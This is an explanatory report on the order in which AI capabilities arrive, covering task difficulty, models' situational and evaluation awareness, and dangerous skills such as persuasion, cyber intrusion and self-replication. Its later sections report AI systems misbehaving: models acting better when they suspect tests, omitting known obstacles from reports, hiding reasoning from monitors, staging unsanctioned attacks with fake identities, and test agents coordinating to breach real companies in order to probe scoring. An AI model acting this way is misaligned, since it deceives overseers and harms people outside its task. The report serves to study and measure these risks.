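Workers' ratings of AI answers to job tasks complicate Erdil's case. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge answers from 41 language models to more than 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks. The workers rated about 55 per cent of answers usable without editing in science, 56 per cent in both computing and management, and 57 per cent in the arts, compared with 69 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair. This suggests that only their physical work protects the trades from AI. It doesn't mean that AI can replace a mechanic, because the repair tasks excluded purely physical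 work and were shorter on average.

### What statistical studies have found

Researchers have tested task length more than any other feature. Mertens and colleagues found that, in workers' ratings, each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. When they applied the same method to METR's data, the drop was 1.08. If AI succeeded at 60 per cent of tasks of a given length, it would succeed at about 53 per cent of tasks ten times as long in the workers' ratings, but only 34 per cent in METR's tests.

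The tasks were very different. METR's agents had to carry out many actions, while the models in the workers' study received all the information they needed and wrote one answer of up to 700 words. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the relationship, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

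The number of dependent steps may matter more than time. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tested agents on tasks done by typing commands. Tasks needing at least 21 commands had success rates of 25 to 41 per cent however long they took, while those needing six to ten had rates of up to 71 per cent. But extra steps don't always make a task harder. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for producing test tasks, added further layers of reasoning to finance problems that a model had already solved. The model still reached the right main conclusion in all twelve runs on six extended problems.

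METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a similar limit to the length rule. Longer competitive programming problems were much harder for models than short ones, but the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. A question about an hour-long video may depend on only two moments.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried to predict how hard tasks from 17 benchmarks would be without running any model on them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean it put them in exactly the right order, and 0 that it did no better than chance. Length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. Combining all the features gave 0.40 when similar tasks were available for comparison, but only 0.23 on an unfamiliar benchmark. Predicting which new skill will come next is closer to the unfamiliar case.

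Human difficulty can be a better guide to AI difficulty among similar tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how difficult individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, using five kinds of puzzles, including sudoku and mazes. The average correlations between people and models were 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as those between models. So the popular version of Moravec's paradox fails within these kinds of puzzles, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI should be expected to master sudoku before laundry.

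Another approach is to rate each task on many features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates 16,108 test questions on 19 scales, each measuring a demand such as knowledge of natural science. The paper defines a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the checking rule. It counted 55 systems in which AI improves through its own repeated attempts, across 22 fields, and rated how hard results in each field are to check. Fields with harder-to-check results tended to have fewer such systems, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Only two of the 55 were in the fields that were hardest to check. The link remained after the paper accounted for how capable AI already was in each field.

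This supports Wei less than it seems to. Tan and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, had their own self-improving system to promote, and could adjust for capability in only 17 fields. They also counted where researchers had built systems, not where capabilities had arrived. The result suggests that researchers give more attention to what is easier to check, so the two rules are hard to tell apart.

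Indexes of jobs have a different problem. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used AI models to rate 17,951 American job tasks on how well they suit reinforcement learning. Its occupation scores correlate at 0.91 with a version of the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but at 0.38 when tasks that need a body are excluded. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both indexes treating physical work as hard for AI. Nobody has tested the newer index against jobs that machines have taken over.

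### How well can the rules forecast what comes next?

Extrapolation works best for skills that models already have to some degree, but even there the errors have been large. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) half the time, with an 80 per cent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By autumn 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about a working week at the same success rate, just over two doublings short of a month. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a month in spring 2027. Even at the original rate of one every seven months, they would reach it around the end of 2027, before the interval begins.

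Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible future changes in the trend, and that growth at the 2024–2025 rate could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. The comparison is rough, since METR has changed its tasks and estimated many of the human times. But it suggests that the interval was too narrow, because it left out the possibility of a better training method.

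Trends also differ between fields. In 2025 METR found that horizons in mathematics, science questions and software were about one to three hours and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put them roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a good forecast for software is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do other work.

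Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 language models will produce usable answers for 88 to 97 per cent of the text tasks they studied. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace. The projection covers only single written answers, not agents doing whole jobs.

Forecasters have no trend to extend for skills that no model has yet. Erdil points to a table from 2016 in which Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Erdil recommends instead estimating how hard a task is from first principles, using the brain as a guide. His own example shows how uncertain such estimates are. He supposes that finding learning methods as good as the brain's could take up to 10⁴⁵ operations, at least 15 orders of magnitude more than developers have used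 so far. If success is equally likely to come at any of those orders of magnitude, and developers cover three of them by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 3/15, or 20 per cent. He halves this to allow for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers could make up for worse methods with more computing power.

The rules are more useful for predicting order than dates, but some of their predictions disagree. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate power plant operators and railway conductors as well suited to reinforcement learning, because their work has clear outcomes and immediate feedback. They rate chief executives and musicians lower than those jobs' exposure to language models would suggest. Erdil would expect AI to do much of the executives' and musicians' work early. Safety regulations may delay the use of AI in power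 plants even if it is capable of the work, so it is fairer to compare when AI first demonstrates each ability. If AI can reliably run a simulated control room well before it can manage a company, that would favour Wei's rule over Erdil's.

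## How early did language models learn about their own situation?

The surveys of 1964 and 2016 asked about tasks that people might want machines to do. Neither covered situational awareness, which language models have since acquired. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model that has it might correctly name the company that made it, or work out that a message probably comes from a safety test and not from a customer. "Knowledge" here means only that the model can use the information, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

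*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, splits situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about oneself, making inferences about one's present situation, and acting on both. A model can have the first part without the others. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues imagine that the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows a fact about himself, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model may know a lot about language models without applying any of it to itself.

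### What people expected

In 1950 Turing considered the objection that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and he expected this in the near future.

Later writers on AI risk associated self-knowledge with much more advanced machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because it understands that people can still stop it, and turns against them once it is strong. Such an AI would need to be good at strategy as well as aware of its own position.

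Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) followed a similar order. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. She assumed training would make Alex a competent, creative planner, and inferred that Alex would understand its own training very well. It would be as obvious to Alex that it was a machine-learning model as that dropped objects fall.

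Cotra expected this understanding to develop gradually. She described a spectrum from video game characters, which have no situational awareness, through mice and dogs to schoolchildren, who can work out what their teachers reward. GPT-3 was near the bottom. With the right prompt it would state that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not consistently predict text about its own design and training, so she called its knowledge "superficial and inconsistent".

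### Why models learned the facts early

Some of Cotra's reasons for expecting Alex to understand its situation also applied to much weaker models. By the early 2020s, pretraining text included papers about language models, code for testing them and news about the companies that make them. A model that has learned what ChatGPT is can better predict an article about it.

A model can't learn much about itself directly from pretraining, because pretraining usually ends before anyone has published a description of the finished model. At best, it learns about its predecessors. Developers fill the gap in later training by teaching a chatbot to state that it is an AI model and that its information stops at a certain date. Cotra (2023) pointed out in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* that this is more helpful than inventing an answer about recent events.

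Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on facts from its training that the prompt does not repeat, an ability they call out-of-context reasoning. They invented seven chatbots with different habits. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its telephone code. The researchers trained language models further on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then asked how Pangolin would reply to a question such as "What's the weather like today?" The prompt did not mention German, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

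| Further training | Average accuracy over seven chatbots |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-3) | 2% |
| The same description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times (GPT-3) | At most 6%, probably noise |
| 300 different wordings of each description (GPT-3) | 17% |
| Different wordings, with the necessary facts split between two documents (LLaMA-13B, the best model) | 9% |

In the hardest version, the prompt mentioned only a company called Latent. Some documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answered in German. Results varied widely between the chatbots, which the averages don't show. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time even in the hardest version.

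Larger models did better. All of them were better at reciting a description than at acting on it, and what they learned depended heavily on wording. After training on a sentence of the form "Smith was the mayor of Icardsville", a model was no more likely to name Smith when asked who the mayor was. Berglund and colleagues also found that a model could learn to favour the more reliable of two conflicting sources. When one invented news source correctly described 75 per cent of the chatbots whose behaviour the model had seen, the model gave that source's answer for new chatbots 92 per cent of the time. This matters because much of the information about AI on the internet is wrong or out of date.

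Their last experiment added reinforcement learning. A small model had to write film reviews as Pangolin, earning up to 1 point for a positive tone and another 10 for writing in German, which the prompt again did not mention. After 500 training steps, models that had been trained on the documents about Pangolin were writing 88 per cent of their reviews in German. Models trained without those documents never earned the larger reward. The documents had made the first group likely enough to try German for the reward to reinforce it, much as reinforcement learning later built on occasional successes in mathematics.

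These were toy experiments, and Berglund and colleagues thought that models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best. In February 2023, Cotra saw only "first inklings" of it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, could search the web and connect a user with something they had tweeted about it. But when people asked a model to write code that would send a request to that same model, it could write working code but did not reliably direct the request to the right model.

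In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a much broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, with seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions. Models had to answer factual questions about themselves, recognise their own writing, predict their own behaviour, distinguish tests from real use, and follow instructions that depended on knowing what they were. All sixteen models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as chat assistants did better than their pretrained-only versions on this test, but not on general knowledge.

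### Asking models whether they are reading a test

During a test of whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence in a long collection of documents, its response included a comment that the sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the first report of evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from real use.

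The simplest way to measure this ability is to show a model a transcript and ask. Joe Needham and colleagues did so in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues refined the method and applied it to twelve models:

- They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use.
- After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to an examiner. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model from a list of twenty.
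- The share of questions to which the model answered "test" became the transcript's suspicion score.
- They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the three leading companies scored highest with its newest model. Google's improvement, from 0.76 to 0.87, is the clearest, because the Anthropic comparison is between a small model and a large one.

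In Needham's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of any model, 0.83, while people scored 0.92. But the same model can get quite different scores on different collections of transcripts, so comparing studies can't show how fast the ability is growing. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Every model that Li and colleagues tested judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use, so part of what looks like recognition of tests is a response to style.

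Even a model with a high AUROC can be wrong most of the time when it flags a conversation as a test, if tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only 0.4 per cent of the conversations it flags will be tests.

Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which they did not test.

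### Why a stated suspicion is an imperfect sign

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on one kind of safety test. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo and OpenAI found a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve o3's capabilities.

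The 2026 system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, describe the same behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that answer without written reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but that may be because they write so little. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

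To detect unstated awareness, researchers look at the activity inside the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six freely available models sixteen pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activity between the paired prompts, which gave them a direction from "evaluator" to "user". They could then measure where a new prompt lay along that direction.

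In every model, the internal score from the best layer separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. The score was also a very poor predictor of which answers would show such a sign. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

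The internal measure has weaknesses of its own. Chats and honesty questions differ in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures that suggest both measures miss cases:

| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of its turns in safety tests |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
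| Unclear internal signal | 9.4% |
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Written remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model wrote that it suspected a test in only about one in 23 of the turns with a clear internal signal of suspicion. But about three-quarters of the turns in which it wrote such a remark had no internal signal. Either the internal measure failed to detect suspicion in those turns, or the model sometimes mentions tests as a stock phrase.

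### Did this awareness come before general capability?

Some situational awareness came before strategic planning. GPT-4, the model behind the Bing chatbot, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned tests in up to a third of some runs, had a time horizon of under an hour. Neither could have carried out anything like the long-term strategy Bostrom and Cotra had in mind.

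Situational awareness has improved along with general ability. Larger models did better in Berglund's experiments, and newer ones are better at recognising tests. But the parts of situational awareness seem to have developed differently. Models learned facts about language models early, from text. Even the distinction between a test and a chat was present after pretraining in the two Olmo models, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Heidari and colleagues found that the distinction became clearer once the developers had trained the models on examples of good answers, and changed little after that.

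Acting on this knowledge seems to have depended more on later training. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with at least a hint of awareness rose from 0.9 per cent after pretraining to 3.4 per cent after training on examples, then to 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning version. In the smaller model, the share did not rise further after the training on examples. The increases in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that later training matters. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded by automatic graders may do better if it considers what the grader will check. But this kind of training also tends to make models write longer reasoning, which gives them more chances to mention a test, so a rise in such remarks may overstate the rise in awareness.

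### Do the models only repeat text about AI?

These measurements leave room for doubt about whether the models have any stable picture of themselves. Companies train chatbots to introduce themselves as AI models, so the introduction alone doesn't prove self-knowledge. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, presumably because its training text contained so many of ChatGPT's answers. Models that recognise a test may also be recognising only a kind of text, since exam questions read differently from customers' messages and pretraining teaches models to tell such differences.

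Cotra expected language models to move gradually from repeating facts about themselves to understanding them, with no sharp line between the two. She compared this to arithmetic, in which small models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 and larger ones began to follow something closer to a method.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give somewhat better evidence than its remarks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that when researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, it became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave better when it suspects a test, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. Thezvi thought it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

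### What this means for test results

If a model behaves better whenever something looks like a test, its test results will be too favourable, whether or not it has a stable self-image.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m* when it does not recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises a share *r* of its tests. Then:

observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *m*

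In Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts. If *r* is 0.29, the true rate of misbehaviour is 1.4 times the observed rate; if *r* is 0.8, it is five times the observed rate. Anthropic considered 29 per cent low enough that, together with its other evidence, it could be reasonably confident it understood the model's behaviour. But if models mostly recognise the extreme scenarios, where misbehaviour would otherwise be most likely, the tests understate the problem by more than the formula suggests.

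Some evaluators have decided that models recognise tests too often for evaluators to work around it. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card, stating that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

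Improvement over time is also hard to interpret. Cotra imagined that a small model needs tens of thousands of examples of good behaviour to pass a safety test, a larger one a thousand, and a very large one only three. The falling number could mean that larger models are naturally inclined to behave well, or that they work out more quickly what the examiners want.

Tests of skill are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it's being tested, because that alone doesn't enable it to produce a valid proof. The model might still exploit a flaw in the scoring or perform below its ability. A high score on a well-designed test is therefore good evidence that a capability has arrived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

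## Which dangerous skills have arrived, and in what order?

A dangerous skill is a capability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or persuading people on a mass scale. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

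| Superpower | Use to an AI that wanted control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

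Bostrom meant skill far beyond everyone else's, so an AI that hacked as well as a competent person would not qualify. He accepted that AIs might have very different strengths, but he thought one strong skill could produce others, since an AI very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. He therefore discussed the six skills mostly as properties of a single very capable system, which suggests that they would arrive close together.

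By 2023 researchers were treating dangerous skills as separate things to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists dangerous capabilities including cyber-offence, persuasion, building new AI systems and self-proliferation. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, computer security, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. They found early signs of these skills but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also asked professional forecasters when models would first score highly on the tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill.

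### Persuasion

Persuasion has the best evidence, because researchers can safely test it on real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes.

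| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two more sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

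The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

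In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a clear effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the last experiment.

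The participants had also agreed to a long conversation with a stranger and were paid for it, whereas a political campaign has to find people willing to chat for 15 minutes. The experiments are strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts in a text conversation, but not that it can change a country's opinions.

### Deception

Language models could deceive people in simple ways before they could do much else on their own. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test in which the model asked an online worker to solve a visual puzzle of the kind websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The test showed that GPT-4 could invent a suitable lie, but human testers had set up the situation and helped the model act, so it didn't show that the model could carry out a long deception.

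The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described more elaborate behaviour in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model was told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but in some runs it also attacked targets outside the exercise, creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The Next Web reported that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

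Another language model simulated the developers and everything else in these tests, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised some of the scenarios as tests.

Developers also find milder deception in models' ordinary work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at keeping its written reasoning from alerting a monitor.

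A model may leave problems out of a report without any plan to deceive, for example because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful. The reader is misled either way, and these omissions became more common as the models became more capable.

Deception is harder to measure than other skills because evaluators can count only the cases they notice, so the published rates could be too low.

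### Help with biological work

Tests of biological knowledge and a trial in a real laboratory gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

Models reached expert level on written tests in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top virologists on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Most of the 68 experts and superforecasters the institute had surveyed did not expect this until after 2030. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that o4-mini scored 45.1 per cent on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, compared with 38.4 per cent for human experts.

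People already had reason to doubt how much such knowledge would help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier RAND experiment in which 45 people planned a hypothetical biological attack on paper. Groups with a language model did not score significantly higher than groups with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models without the usual biological safeguards. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

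Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result:

| Group | Median forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

One group had four successes and the other had five, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists among the forecasters were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for the group with AI.

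The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated the typical benefit at a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

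Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to hold a tool.

Models have improved since then, but perhaps less in biology than in other fields. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test of how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out alone in a simulated laboratory. Until someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, nobody can be confident about how much they would help a novice.

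### Intrusion into computer systems

Measured progress was faster in intrusion than in any other dangerous skill. AISI tests intrusion partly with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over through a long series of steps. The table combines results from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

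| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% |
| 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | About 50% |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, a second undefended network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a network with strong security | 12 of 12 attempts |

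The Last Ones is a cybersecurity test with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

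The test was easier than AISI had intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models start with some access to internal systems, though without login details. There were also no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. But AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could produce better results.

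According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expected freely downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach a similar level during 2027.

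OpenAI's own ratings follow a similar order. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger protection, has two main thresholds. A model at "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one at "Critical" could create new ways. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical for cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also reached Critical for cybersecurity, but only High for biology and AI self-improvement.

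These ratings are a company's judgements about its own products, and a cautious company may declare a threshold crossed before it has proof. Infobae also reports that the security firm Irregular found GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that no model defeated a fully protected target or solved the 15 hardest challenges.

Real attackers were using AI by the autumn of 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) describes an attack that still had some of the European Union's digital tools offline in November. Canada then reported intruders in its government networks and a breach of its export permit system, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canadian officials suspected that the attackers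 were using AI tools, and said many of the methods were already well known but AI made them faster.

These attacks show that attackers now use AI to help them break into systems, which no simulation could show. They are much weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because it is unclear from the public accounts how much of the work the attackers did themselves.

### Attacks that escaped from tests

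The clearest evidence of AI agents attacking real targets without human direction came from accidents during testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

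The attack combined intrusion with coordination among hundreds of agents. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, but it had not asked them to carry out this attack or to coordinate.

There were other cases that summer. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI also had an incident, involving both Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its evaluations.

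These incidents are better evidence of skill than results from a simulated network, because nobody had designed the targets to be attacked. But they are weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, since most users don't give agents hacking tasks.

### Self-replication

To replicate itself, a model would have to copy itself onto computers outside its developers' control and keep the copies running without human help. Researchers usually test these steps separately because a complete test could be dangerous.

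Sid Black and colleagues at AISI published such a set of tests, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. Its 20 kinds of task cover obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's own files, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

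Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If attempts are independent, a model needs only this chance of success on each one to meet the standard:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7 per cent

An escaped model might not get ten attempts, since a failed one could alert somebody. It would also have to complete every stage. With a 50 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴).

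An AI model can copy itself easily if it already has access to its own files and a suitable computer. In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two freely available models, given both, made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The experiment did not test the hardest parts, which are obtaining the files and the computer.

The 2026 intrusion results suggest that newer models would do much better at several of these tasks. There is still no public evidence that a leading model has completed the whole process against real security and then kept itself running.

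### The order so far

| Date | Skill | Type of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Telling a useful lie | Staged test with a real person | Clear, but one case |
| April 2025 | Expert answers about virology | Test | Strong for knowledge only |
| April 2025 | Parts of self-replication | Tests | Moderate for the parts, weak for the whole |
| Summer 2025 | Helping novices in a laboratory | Trial with people | No significant benefit found, and newer models untested |
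| Late 2025 to spring 2026 | Out-persuading experts in text | Trials with people | Strong, though most of the effect faded |
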